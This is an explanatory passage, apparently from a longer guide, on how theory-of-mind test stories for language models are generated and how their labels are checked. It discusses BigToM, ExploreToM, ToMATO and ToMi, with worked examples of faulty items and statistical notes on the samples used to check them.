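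With CogToM, testers also lose the ability to change one feature of a story and leave everything else alone. Within a task, every story has the same number of questions in the same form, so a tester can compare social settings. But different tasks have different stories, questions and answer options. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions and 62% on a task about what people know from what they have seen. The difference might come from the mental states involved or from the way the items are written.

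A large number of items can also make a test seem more varied than it is. GPT-5.1 couldn't write usable new items for a task about how a group of objects looks from another person's position, so the team took five example scenes and had a script replace the nouns. The resulting 300 questions make up 60% of the perception category, where the models' median accuracy was about 20%. Tong and colleagues see this as a basic weakness in the models' ability to imagine what others perceive. That may be right, but a misleading layout in one of the five scenes could affect dozens of answers. The median is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is another reason to check the items.

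### Mental states that change

CogToM's scenes are short and mostly separate. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *DynToM*, which follows two people through five connected scenes and includes questions about how one of them changes. It has 1,100 such sequences, with 71 questions about each.

A program first picks a place and two characters from lists of names, occupations, education levels and personality types. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then plans the main character's belief, emotion, intention and action in each scene, along with the reasons for any changes. It writes the dialogue only after finishing this plan. The questions, correct answers and wrong options all come from the plan.

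The plan is a little like a storyboard of mental states instead of physical events. In one sequence, John first believes that his colleague Beverly might think less of him because of his education, and later believes that she respects his skills. The plan doesn't record what Beverly actually thinks, so a program can't use it to tell whether John's beliefs are true.

The plan also doesn't control how much the dialogue and its introduction reveal. The introduction to the first scene states that John feels insecure about his education, so a question about his emotion in that scene mostly tests reading comprehension. GPT-4o scored between 81% and 95% on questions about a single scene, but between 45% and 56% on questions about changes.

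Some of the questions about changes have options that are hard to tell apart. One asks why Melissa's emotion changes after a conversation with Jerry. The stored answer is "Positive interaction with Jerry affects her emotions." The wrong options include "Jerry's conversation influences her belief" and "Feeling appreciated changes her intention," which also describe things that happen in the story. Of the 16 options, only the correct one contains the word "emotions," so a model could find it by matching words, but GPT-4o answered incorrectly with both prompts tried. People averaged 78% on a sample of the full test, against GPT-4o's 64%, and options like these may explain some of the mistakes made by both people and GPT-4o.

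DToM-Track, a later dialogue test described in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026), gives the designer more control over timing. Two language models act out a ten-turn conversation in which each character has private information. The plan schedules a minimum number of belief changes, none before turn 4, each caused by a character being corrected, learning something or adopting a new goal. The designer knows when a belief is supposed to change, but still depends on the models to make the change clear in the dialogue.

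## Using a language model to write the stories

A designer can rely less on language models than DynToM and DToM-Track do by leaving fewer choices to them. In ExploreToM, the model only rewrites events that a program has chosen. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write separate sentences, which a program then combined into the 5,000 items of BigToM. The models have the most freedom in *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), where two of them act out a conversation and their private thoughts become the correct answers.

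| Test | What the model writes | What the designer fixes | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | new wording for a finished story | the events and everyone's beliefs | the belief tracker |
| BigToM | one sentence for each slot in a template | which sentences go into each story | the choice of sentences |
| ToMATO | both sides of a conversation, with thoughts | the situation, goals and personalities | the thoughts |

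### Rewording a finished story

ExploreToM's search produces a bare list of actions, such as "Beth left the kitchen." Turning the list into natural prose is called infilling, and Sclar and colleagues have the model do it one action at a time:

$$SI(i)=\text{infill}\big(a_i,\ SI(i-1),\ d_i,\ g\big),\qquad SI(0)=c$$

Here $SI(i)$ is the prose after $i$ actions, $a_i$ is the next action, and $d_i$ is an instruction about style, such as using up to two sentences or turning the action into a conversation. $g$ stands for the characters' goals, and $c$ is an opening that sets the scene. The model writes one action at a time to keep the events in order, because the labels depend on that order. After each step, a language model judge checks that everything in the belief tracker still holds in the new prose, and the program discards versions that fail.

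Suppose Anne and Beth are in a kitchen with an apple in the fridge. Beth leaves, and Anne moves the apple to the drawer. According to the tracker, Beth will search the fridge. Here are three ways a model might rewrite the last action:

| Rewritten action | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|
| Anne took the apple out of the fridge and tucked it into the drawer. | It is still the fridge, and the reader has to work it out. |
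| "I'm putting the apple in the drawer," Anne called down the hall to Beth. | It is now the drawer, so the label is wrong. |
| Anne tucked the apple into the drawer, while Beth went on thinking it was in the fridge. | It is still the fridge, but the story gives it away. |

The judge should reject the second version. The third gives no grounds for rejection, because Beth's belief matches what the tracker recorded. It may pass more easily than the first, since the judge doesn't have to infer anything. Stopping such leaks requires a separate check for sentences that state what a character thinks or doesn't know.

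Such leaks did occur. In a test with Llama-3.1-70B, average accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.61 after infilling, and Sclar and colleagues name explicit mental states as one key reason. The selection of stories may be another, since the search had picked ones that a model got wrong in their original wording. Some of those mistakes probably depended on that wording, so any rewrite would have removed them. Infilling a random sample of stories as well would help separate the two effects.

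The rise was also very uneven. Accuracy rose by seven or eight percentage points on stories built around chatting, but from 12% to 73% on one set in which people moved objects between containers and rooms. If all 18 sets of stories are weighted equally, the average rise is about 21 points. The reported rise of 12 points presumably gives more weight to the chat stories, because more of them remained after infilling.

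One attempt at infilling succeeded for 81% of the stories with neither quality checks nor a demand for varied wording, 73% with strict quality checks alone, and about 40% with both. Demanding variety therefore lowered the success rate much more than checking quality did. A story passes only if every action in it passes, so the rate for single actions is much higher than 40%. If a story has ten actions and each rewrite passes 91% of the time, the whole story passes only 39% of the time. Longer stories have more actions that can fail, so a designer who tries each story only once will lose a larger share of the long ones.

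Sclar and colleagues use the infilled stories only for training. They test models on the bare structures, because a human reader agreed with 99% of the labels on the structures but only 89% of the labels on the infilled stories.

Getachew and Saparov rewrote stories more cautiously, giving GPT-4o-mini each StorySim sentence separately and asking it to change the phrasing but keep the meaning. GPT-4's accuracy was similar on the original and paraphrased stories at most mislead distances. The differences were largest in the setting with hallways and doors. Differences below about nine percentage points could be due to chance, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

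Rewording ToMi's stories had done far more damage to models trained on them, but GPT-4 had no such attachment to StorySim's exact sentences.

Rewriting a whole story at once is riskier. Getachew and Saparov print a story that GPT-4o polished after being told not to add events. In the original, Alice and Charlie exchange phone numbers at a store, Bob comes to the store, and then Alice goes to a café. By StorySim's rule, Bob sees where she goes, so he thinks she is at the café. In the polished version, Alice and Charlie exchange numbers "before parting ways," Bob stops by the store, and "meanwhile" Alice goes to the café. All the events are still there, but Alice may have left before Bob arrived, so the reader can't tell whether he knows where she went. The polished story is only an illustration and has no question attached. If a tester had asked "Where does Bob think Alice is?", the story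 would not have shown whether the stored answer was right.

### Filling in a causal template

BigToM starts from a small model of how a mind works, in which what people see affects what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together affect what they do. Gandhi and colleagues turned this model into a template with a slot for each part and asked GPT-4 to write exactly one sentence per slot. Each prompt included three finished examples and asked for three new ones.

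One of the resulting situations is about a barista called Noor:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | Noor works in a busy coffee shop. |
| Desire | She wants to make a drink for a customer who asked for oat milk. |
| First action | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
| Initial belief | She believes the pitcher contains oat milk. |
| Causal event | A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. |
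| What she sees | She sees the swap, or she doesn't. |
| Later action | She goes back to the fridge for oat milk, or she uses what is in the pitcher. |

A program builds different tests by including some of these sentences and leaving others out. In a forward belief item, the story includes what Noor saw, and the question is what she believes is in the pitcher. In a forward action item, the story is the same, but the question is what she will do. In a backward belief item, the story leaves out what she saw and includes what she did later. If she makes the drink with the milk in the pitcher, she presumably believes it is oat milk.

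Each of these three inferences has a true-belief and a false-belief version, and each version can include or omit the sentence about Noor's initial belief. The program can also replace the causal event with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play. The pitcher then still contains oat milk whether or not Noor notices the musician, so a model can't succeed if it treats everything Noor sees as changing her belief. Together, these variations give $3\times2\times2\times2=24$ conditions. A simpler question about whether Noor's first action leads to her initial belief brings the total to 25. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates, which gives $200\times25=5{,}000$ test items.

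Two conditions can differ by a single sentence, so the controls can isolate that sentence's effect. On backward belief items, stating the character's initial belief lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 62% on the true-belief versions, where that belief is the wrong answer. It raised accuracy from 53% to 77% on the false-belief versions, where that belief is the right answer. GPT-4 evidently tended to choose whatever belief the story had stated, which neither score alone would have revealed.

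The program sets the correct answer by choosing which sentences to include. If it includes "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk," the correct answer is that Noor believes the milk is oat milk. This works as long as GPT-4's sentences convey what they are meant to, and it is more reliable for forward questions than for backward ones. People correctly answered only 82% of the backward true-belief items and 72% of the backward false-belief items. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about whether the character had found out what had happened. For example, Noor might have seen the swap and decided that the customer wouldn't notice.

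Another backward item has a different weakness. Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. The stored answer is that she believes there is a pearl inside, since otherwise she wouldn't bother. But she has to swim right up to the oyster, where she could see that it is open.

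Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of BigToM's items, or around 150 of the 5,000, contain errors in common sense. These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because all 25 versions of a situation share most of their sentences. Six bad templates would be enough to produce 150 bad items. For the same reason, a tester interested in how well a model handles different everyday situations should treat BigToM as 200 examples.

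GPT-4 both wrote BigToM and took the test, which looks circular. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing the items and answering them are different tasks. GPT-4 writes out the whole situation, including what Noor sees and what she does next, but when it takes the test it has to infer whatever the program has left out. The researchers also had Anthropic's Claude 2 write a set of items. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. GPT-4 therefore probably gained little from having written the test.

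The circularity is a bigger concern for questions about actions. The answer to a belief question follows from what Noor saw, but the answer to an action question is GPT-4's prediction of what a barista would do. A real barista who saw the swap might ask the coworker about it. The expected answer is usually still clear because the question offers only two options, one for each belief. The circularity would matter more if the test asked models to describe the action in their own words.

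### Acting out the characters

In ToMATO, two copies of Llama-3-70B play characters in a conversation, with no belief tracker or plot template. Shinoda and colleagues took 160 situations from SOTOPIA, an existing set of role-playing exercises, and assigned five pairs of characters to each, making 800 conversations. Each copy has a goal and a personality, described by five traits such as agreeable or disagreeable, and can't see the other's.

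Before each line of dialogue, the model has to finish a thought the program has begun. In one conversation, Alice's thoughts begin "I feel" and Bob's begin "I think that she feels." The thoughts appear in parentheses, so the program can delete them before passing the line to the other model. At one point Alice feels frustrated, but Bob, who has seen only her words, thinks she feels relieved.

The program then uses a fixed pattern to ask what Bob thinks Alice feels at that point. The correct answer is Bob's hidden thought, and the three wrong options are thoughts he had at other points in the conversation. Starting the thoughts with "I want," "I will," "I know" or "I think" gives questions about desires, intentions, knowledge and beliefs.

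Taking the wrong options from the same character avoids a common giveaway, which is that wrong options people write on purpose tend to be shorter than the correct one. Some clues remain, because a simple word-overlap baseline scored 37% on ToMATO, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

The method can also produce questions with two right answers. If Alice is frustrated throughout the conversation, her thoughts at different points may be nearly the same. Another problem is that the dialogue may not reveal a thought at all. The model writes the thought first, so the next line will often reflect it, but a character who is trying to be polite may hide it completely. Shinoda and colleagues kept 753 conversations, and one question for each of the 14 lines in a conversation would make about 10,500 questions. The finished test has 5,400, so about half appear to have failed the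 checks by people and GPT-4o mini.

In ToMATO, misunderstandings arise without the designer planning them, because each character really can't see the other's thoughts. They can concern feelings or intentions as easily as beliefs. To identify them, three people and GPT-4o mini compare, for example, what Alice felt with what Bob thought she felt. If most of the people and the model agree that Bob was at least partly wrong, the question goes into a separate false-belief set. Sally–Anne generators instead create the false belief deliberately, by arranging for Sally to be out of the room. ToMATO's designer has less control and can't create 100 misunderstandings with everything else held constant.

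This test may be circular too. Llama-3-70B, which wrote the conversations, scored 76%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini at 73.5%, possibly because its own characters were easier for it to interpret. However, Google's Gemma 2, which is much smaller at nine billion parameters, scored 75% without that advantage.

### Whether newer models can follow a storyboard

ToMATO has no plot for a language model to follow. By contrast, a model that wrote a whole Sally–Anne story from a storyboard would have to keep track of who was in which room.

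Even recent models may not be reliable enough to write the stories. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 prompts for finding contradictions in long stories. It reports that models can write tens of thousands of words but often contradict facts, character traits and rules they have established. Two of its four tasks, expanding a short outline into a full story and filling in the events between a given beginning and ending, are close to what a theory-of-mind generator would need.

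A 200-word false-belief story offers far fewer chances for contradiction than a novel, so models should do better on it. But a slip that hardly matters in a novel, such as putting a character back in the kitchen without describing their return, can change the answer to every question about a Sally–Anne story.

ExploreToM assumes that a model is more reliable when it handles one action at a time. A tester could check this directly by adapting the design of *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026). It gives six models 160 short-story tasks, each in two versions, one with all the requirements at once and one that introduces them in stages. The tester would replace its requirements, which cover matters such as setting, tone, length and the ending, with requirements about who must witness which event.

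### Lighthouses and people called Elias

Models that write consistent stories may still write the same ones repeatedly. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examined about 20,000 model-written stories and found that 66.6% contained some combination of a lighthouse, a character called Elias and a keeper. A lighthouse appeared in just over half of them. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret."

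The sameness goes beyond names and places. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories people wrote in response to prompts on an online forum. The models' stories were more similar to one another than the human stories were, according to both human readers and automatic methods. Telling a model what to avoid and raising its temperature, which makes its output more random, did little to reduce the similarity.

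Names are easier to fix. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 20 models and 44,782 stories, found that banning overused names shifts the repetition to other names. A method that has the model draft names and rejects unsuitable ones did much better. Its sampling step alone removed 89% of the excess repetition, and adding a running record of names raised this to 95%. Even more simply, a test designer can have the program draw names from a long list, as Nadgir and colleagues do, and tell the model to use them.

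Repeated names do little harm to a belief test as long as each story keeps its characters distinct, but repeated plots are more serious. BigToM's template already requires something to change while a person may or may not be watching. If GPT-4 also kept choosing workplaces where a colleague swaps one ingredient for another, the 200 situations would include far fewer distinct ones. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overproduce some situations, put people in stereotyped roles and give items similar sentence structures. A designer can limit the repetition by having the program choose the setting and the kind of change as well, leaving the model to write only the details.

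### Plain templates or natural prose

Because of these problems, some designers prefer to keep the template sentences. Suzuki and colleagues do this in AnaToM so that wording can't affect their comparisons. The jump from 12% to 73% after infilling shows why this might be a concern. Getachew and Saparov use simple sentences in StorySim for a related reason, to make it less likely that a wrong answer comes from misreading.

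But plain sentences can cause difficulties too. On StorySim's 100-event stories, DeepSeek's R1 most often failed because it ran out of space to reason. In a printed example, R1 lists who entered which room, flags a possible typo where there is none, goes back to check, and starts again. Few people would tell a story in a hundred nearly identical sentences about people entering rooms, and such sentences are hard to keep straight. R1 may have lost track of the events before it got to what anyone believed.

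Critics mainly object to what the stories leave out. Shinoda and colleagues argue that most existing tests differ from real life because they cover few mental states other than belief, rarely include false beliefs about those other states, and have characters whose personalities don't matter. The papers introducing two other tests, SimpleToM and CharToM, also argue that template stories miss how people infer mental states in real contexts.

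Natural prose from a language model only partly brings the stories closer to real life. A story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias is not obviously more realistic than one about Sally and her marble. BigToM's coffee shop is an everyday place, but the story still states whether Noor saw the swap. In a real coffee shop, an observer would have to work that out from where Noor was standing and what she was doing.

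The naturalness of the prose can therefore be chosen separately from how much the reader has to infer. For example, a template could produce this plain story: "The milk in the sealed carton has gone sour. Priya puts the carton in her basket and walks to the checkout." Neither sentence mentions what Priya sees or believes, so the reader has to work that out from knowing that shoppers can't usually taste milk before they buy it.

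For most purposes, it is probably best to keep the template version as the main test and use an infilled version of the same stories, with the same questions, as a second condition. The difference between the two scores measures the effect of the prose, provided the labels are still correct. Stories like Priya's can form a third condition, but their labels need more care, because you can't tell from a list of witnesses whether Priya might have noticed a swollen carton or an expired date.

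## Checking generated items by hand

A generator can confirm that each stored answer agrees with its record of who saw what, but not that a reader would reconstruct the same events from the text. The story about Priya and the sour milk shows how a reader's understanding can differ from the record. Somebody has to read the stories and answer the questions to find such differences.

### The apple in the pantry

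ToMi's stories include the container an object is in but often omit the room. In their SymbolicToM paper, Sclar and colleagues showed people one such story with two different sets of nouns. In the story, Oliver and Ethan go into a front yard, and Liam goes into the kitchen. Ethan then leaves the yard for the kitchen, and afterward Oliver moves an object from a basket to a second container. The question is where Ethan thinks the object is.

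ToMi's labelled answer is the basket, regardless of which nouns the story uses. When the story used a hat and a box, 80% of people gave that answer, but only 20% did when it used an apple and a pantry.

Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, and Ethan is in the kitchen when the apple goes into the pantry. Many readers presumably imagined Oliver carrying the apple indoors, where Ethan would see it. To reach the label, they had to infer that Oliver is still in the yard because no sentence mentions him leaving, that the basket must be there too because he takes the apple out of it, and that Ethan therefore saw the apple in the basket before he left. The first inference depends on a ToMi convention that a newcomer wouldn't know.

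The experiment had only 20 participants. If ten saw each version, eight chose the basket for the hat and two chose it for the apple. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time, so the nouns probably mattered. The experiment tested only one plot with two pairs of nouns, too few to estimate how many other ToMi stories have the same problem, but any container that people associate with a particular room could cause it.

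A program would pass both versions because its records place the pantry in the front yard. Comparing the readers' answers with one another might not have revealed the problem either, since most readers rejected the label and may well have agreed on the pantry.

Sclar and colleagues added location sentences to ToMi that remove the ambiguity. In this example, the reader would learn that the basket is in the front yard and, after the move, that the pantry is there too. A pantry in a front yard is strange, but its location is now clear. Every story gets these sentences, so they don't create a new shortcut. A designer starting from scratch could also give each room its own list of containers.

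### Wrong labels on second-order questions

Some of ToMi's labels for certain kinds of second-order false-belief questions were wrong under any reading of the story. In *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) report that they found these errors while looking through questions their model had supposedly got wrong. They corrected the problem and generated a new set of 1,000 stories. Sclar and colleagues also corrected the labels in their version.

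*Neural Theory-of-Mind* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) includes a story that shows how easily a program could store the wrong answer. Ella and Oliver are in a laundry room, and some slippers are in a box. Ella leaves, and Oliver moves the slippers to a basket. The test question is where Ella thinks Oliver will look for them. She missed the move, so the answer is the box. Oliver himself would look in the basket, so a program that looked up his belief, instead of Ella's belief about it, would store the basket as the answer.

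The reverse question wouldn't expose that bug. Oliver thinks Ella will look in the box, and she really would, so the faulty program would still give the right answer. True-belief stories wouldn't expose it either.

The published scores suggest that ToMi's error was something like this. The memory network's results on the original ToMi imply that about 28% of its second-order questions were false-belief questions. On the corrected set, Arodi and Cheung's learned model scored 75% on true-belief questions, 94% on false-belief questions and 85% on all second-order questions together. If $f$ is the share of false-belief questions, then

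$$75(1-f)+94f=85,\qquad f=\frac{10}{19}\approx 0.53$$

So the share seems to have roughly doubled, while the same calculation for first-order questions gives about 20% before and after. One would expect this if the old labels gave the real location whenever a question asked what an absent character thinks about the person who moved the object. The estimate relies on rounded scores and assumes both sets had a similar mix of stories.

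If that estimate is about right, a quarter of the second-order labels changed, or around 8% of all labels in ToMi. The effect on joint accuracy would be much larger. Each story has two second-order questions, so between a quarter and a half of the stories would contain a wrong label, and a perfect reader's joint accuracy would be at most 50% to 75%. Later work such as *TimeToM* (2024) uses a version with corrected labels and stated container locations. Anyone comparing two ToMi scores should check that both come from the same version.

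Corrections need checking too. For second-order questions, Arodi and Cheung's model finds when each of the two characters left for good and answers with the object's location at the earlier of those times. This rule works for Ella and Oliver, but it treats a character who comes back as never having left, so it fails on the drill story. There, Lena leaves, Omar moves the drill from the crate to the locker and leaves, and Lena returns. The rule uses the time of Omar's exit, so it answers that Omar thinks Lena will look in the locker. The correct answer is the crate, because Omar doesn't know that she came back. A tester who used this rule to relabel stories would fix some wrong labels but introduce others.

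### How to run a hand check

The readers should get exactly what the model gets, including any rules in the prompt, and they shouldn't see the stored answer. A reader who sees "basket" beside the question will tend to look for reasons it could be right. It also helps if the readers had no part in writing the generator. Somebody who knows that Hi-ToM's speakers expect everyone to trust them may not notice that the prompt leaves this out.

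Two people should answer each item separately. Besides the normal options, they need one for stories that don't settle the question, and space to give their reason. Without the extra option, a reader who finds a story ambiguous has to guess, and half of those guesses may match the label by chance.

The sample should cover every combination of story type and question order, since different combinations may use different parts of the code. ToMi has three story types and six questions, so two items from each combination make 36. Hi-ToM has three story lengths, stories with and without conversation, and five orders, which makes 30 combinations and 60 items. If a bug spoiled every item in one of Hi-ToM's combinations, this sample would always include two of the spoiled items, while a purely random sample of 60 would miss them all about 13% of the time.

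Grouping items by order and story type may be too coarse, though. In ToMi, the important difference was probably whether the question asked about the absent character's view of the mover or the mover's view of the absent character, so it is safer to treat those as separate combinations. Checking two items will often miss a bug that affects only a tenth of the items in a combination, so it is worth checking more from any combination with complicated belief updates.

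Once this sample is complete, the tester can also check items that strong models get wrong, which is how Arodi and Cheung found ToMi's errors. The tester should leave these items out of any estimate of the overall error rate because they are more likely than average to be faulty. Correcting only these items would also inflate the models' scores, since wrong labels that match a model's mistakes would remain.

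The next job is to work out why readers and labels disagree:

| What the two readers do | Likely cause | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer, and it isn't the label | wrong label, or a text that implies something the program doesn't know | the belief tracker, then the template |
| They give different answers, or find the story unclear | ambiguous text | the template |
| They accept the label after hearing an extra rule | unstated convention | the prompt |
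| One disagrees, then changes their mind on rereading | a slip | nowhere |

The table is only a guide to where to start. The apple and pantry example would fall in the first row even though ToMi's tracker worked correctly, so someone still has to work through the story by hand.

Careful reading turns up problems in two items that Gandhi and colleagues print from BigToM. In one, a teacher called Azola believes that the package on her doorstep contains a book she ordered. The wind blows it away, and a neighbor leaves a package with a scarf in it. Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book." The question is whether she believes the package contains the book or the scarf. The stored answer is the scarf, presumably because she went to look for the original package knowing what was in the new one. But "the package" could also mean the one she has just retrieved, which would make the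 answer the book. Asking about the package on the doorstep would fix the question.

The other item is a control story about a baker called Naveen, in which nothing happens to his oven. The question is whether he believes that the oven is hot or that it is "affected by the power outage." The stored answer, that he believes it is hot, is correct, but the question reveals an outage that the story never mentions. The program had replaced the outage with an irrelevant event and kept the original question. Half of BigToM's 24 main conditions use the same swap, so the same problem could occur wherever the wording of a question reveals the missing event.

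Changing the generator so that control stories get their own questions would fix every affected item, while editing Naveen's question would fix only one. Regenerating the old stories from the same random seed and listing every label that changed would then show whether the repair affected items that were fine. The faulty story and its hand-worked answer should become a permanent test of the program. Finally, new readers should check a new sample, because the old readers now know what the designer meant.

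### What the published checks found

| Test | Who checked | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | the research team | reviewed stories, questions and answers | no figures |
| ExploreToM, before infilling | apparently one person | answered 100 questions on 12 stories | 99% matched the labels |
| ExploreToM, after infilling | apparently one person | answered 100 questions on 12 other stories | 89% matched the labels |
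| StorySim | 12 students | answered 50 questions each | 96% on average |
| BigToM | 200 people | rated 30 items each | higher ratings than two human-written sets |
| BigToM | 20 people | answered questions | 82% and 72% on the hardest kinds |
| CogToM | 42 graduate students | answered in pairs and flagged problems | 66% to 100% agreement within pairs, depending on the task |

These percentages measure different things. ExploreToM's figures are about the labels, and StorySim's are about how well people do. CogToM's range is how often two people agree with each other, whether or not they agree with the stored answer.

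He and colleagues reviewed Hi-ToM's items to make sure they were consistent and logically correct. The paper doesn't give the number of items reviewed, the number of reviewers or the errors they found. Hi-ToM has about 120 stories and 600 questions, so they could have checked everything. But reviewers checking for consistency start from the designer's rules, so they could easily pass the disputed questions about who trusts whom.

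Getachew and Saparov gave StorySim's questions to twelve undergraduate and graduate students who didn't know the task. The students averaged 96%, or about 24 wrong answers out of 600. If these were the 100-event stories from the main experiments, each student read 5,000 sentences about people entering rooms, and a few slips would be natural. However, the average doesn't distinguish slips from bad labels. If each student missed a different two questions, that would suggest tired readers, whereas if all twelve had the same questions and missed the same two, that would suggest two bad labels. Publishing the number of wrong answers for each item would show which explanation is right.

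That 4% error rate is also why one reader isn't enough. In a sample of 60 items with perfect labels, one reader will mistakenly reject two or three labels. If two readers make mistakes independently, they will both be wrong about the same item only about once in 600 items. So when both reject a label, the label or the text is probably at fault.

For BigToM, two of the researchers first judged 100 templates, covering 2,500 items. They agreed 93.94% of the time on whether the story followed the assigned structure. This figure overstates how reliable their judgments were, because both approved nearly all the templates and would have agreed most of the time by chance. The published averages are consistent with 99 templates rather than 100, of which one researcher rejected eight and the other four. They disagreed on six, so only three templates were rejected by both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects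 for chance agreement, is about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Gandhi and colleagues then paid 200 people to rate how understandable, coherent and unambiguous the items were. Each of the 200 BigToM items in this study got 20 ratings. On average, the BigToM items scored 1.15 points higher than items from SocialIQa, a large set written by crowdworkers, and 0.26 points higher than items written by researchers. But all the rated BigToM items asked what a character believes after seeing or missing an event, so the ratings didn't cover the backward questions, which people found hardest and which include the one about Azola's package.

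CogToM has the most informative check. Its team of 49 included 42 graduate students in philosophy and AI. Two of them answered each question independently and flagged any problems, and another person settled the disputes. Tong and colleagues publish the results for each task, as they stood before the final corrections:

| Task | Two people agreed | Both agreed with GPT-5.1's answer | Somebody flagged a problem | Found to be defective |
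|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location false belief | 96% | 95% | 11% | 7% |
| Second-order false belief | 72% | 70% | 16% | 11% |
| Persuasion | 100% | 83% | 0% | 17% |

In the persuasion task, people always agreed with each other but rejected GPT-5.1's answer 17% of the time. Nobody flagged a problem with these questions, which suggests that the text was clear and the labels were wrong. In the second-order task, the readers disagreed with each other on 28% of the questions, but the final reviewer found only 11% defective. Many of the other disputed questions may just have been hard. The location task shows that an item can be faulty even when everyone gives the same answer.

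Part of CogToM seems not to have been checked this way. The main text reports 100% human agreement on perception tasks where models scored below 30%. But according to the appendix, the spatial questions made from five scenes, which make up most of the category, did not go through the usual annotation stage, so it isn't clear where the 100% comes from.

### What a sample of 100 can show

When Sclar and colleagues found that 89 of 100 labels on infilled ExploreToM stories were right, the true rate could still have been a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

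$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed proportion, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.89$ and $n=100$, the interval runs from about 81% to 94%. For the 99 out of 100 before infilling, it runs from about 95% to 99.8%.

Both intervals are too narrow because the formula treats the 100 questions as independent. They came from only 12 stories, about eight questions each, and one misleading sentence can spoil several questions at once. Two bad stories could account for all 11 disagreements. A rough correction replaces $n$ with

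$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per story and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors cluster within stories, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The paper doesn't report $\rho$. If it were 0.2, the 100 questions would be worth about 40 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 76% to 95%.

For the same number of answers, a tester learns more from one question on each of 100 stories than from eight questions on each of 12, but has to read more. The best way to measure how infilling affects the labels is to ask the same questions about the same stories before and after infilling. ExploreToM's two samples used different questions and different randomly chosen stories, so part of the ten-point drop could come from the choice of stories.

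A sample with no errors also leaves some doubt. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the items is bad, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent items is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $\varepsilon\approx 3/n$, so 60 clean items suggest an error rate below about 5%, and 300 suggest one below about 1%. If the 60 items come from only 12 stories and errors always affect whole stories, up to about 22% of the stories could still be bad.

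Labeling errors also limit the score a perfect reader can get. If 11% of the labels are unusable, that score may be only about 89%. With two answer options, a perfect reader will always lose the mark when the label is wrong but will get about half the marks when the text is truly ambiguous, so the ceiling would be nearer 94% if all 11% were ambiguous. ToMi's version of joint accuracy covers six questions per story, so an 11% error rate spread randomly over the questions would lower a perfect reader's score to $0.89^6$, or about 50%.

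Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, point out that published results for language models range from near-human to near-zero. Much of that range must come from differences between models and between tasks, but it is hard to know how much comes from the models without an estimate of each test's ceiling. A model that scores well above the ceiling is also suspicious, since it may have learned the generator's mistakes from training on the same kind of story.

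### Using a language model as the checker

Reading hundreds of stories is slow, so designers often use a language model to check them. ExploreToM used a model to judge stories during infilling, but the human reader still disagreed with 11% of the labels on infilled stories. This may be partly because the model checked one action at a time, and two sentences that are acceptable separately can be confusing together.

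In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues first tried to generate BigToM with two OpenAI models older than GPT-4, adding steps in which the model criticized and then revised its own stories. The stories improved but still had many mistakes. Generating everything in one step with GPT-4 worked better.

CogToM, released in January 2026, gives more recent evidence. When two people agreed on a second-order false-belief question, GPT-5.1 gave the same answer about 98% of the time, and the figure for location false beliefs was similar. On these clear questions, the model was nearly as good as another human reader. When the two people disagreed on a second-order question, GPT-5.1 matched one of them about 97% of the time. A tester who accepted any label that GPT-5.1 and one person both supported would therefore have approved almost all the disputed questions, which most needed another look.

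The persuasion task is a worse case. GPT-5.1 wrote both the questions and the answers, and 17% of its answers were wrong according to everyone who read them. If GPT-5.1 had also judged the answers, it would probably have approved many of its own mistakes. A model from a different company might have caught more of them, although models trained on similar data may make similar errors.

A model also can't reliably check a question it can't answer. Getachew and Saparov found that, on StorySim's long stories, GPT-5.4 did extremely well on factual versions of the questions but struggled with the second-order belief versions. Newer models are probably better, but a designer trying to write questions that the best models fail can't rely on those models to confirm the labels.

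Models are more useful for deciding which items people should read. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 50 are bad. A model answers them all without seeing the labels, and the program flags every item where the model's answer differs from the label. If this catches 40 of the bad items and wrongly flags 95 good ones, people have to read 135 items instead of 1,000. The 865 unflagged items still contain ten bad ones, a rate of just over 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was that low, people would have to check a random sample of about 260 unflagged items and find no bad ones.

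People must decide on each flagged item. If the program deletes every item on which GPT-5.1 disagrees with the label, GPT-5.1 will score 100% on the rest.

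## Interpreting the scores models get on generated stories

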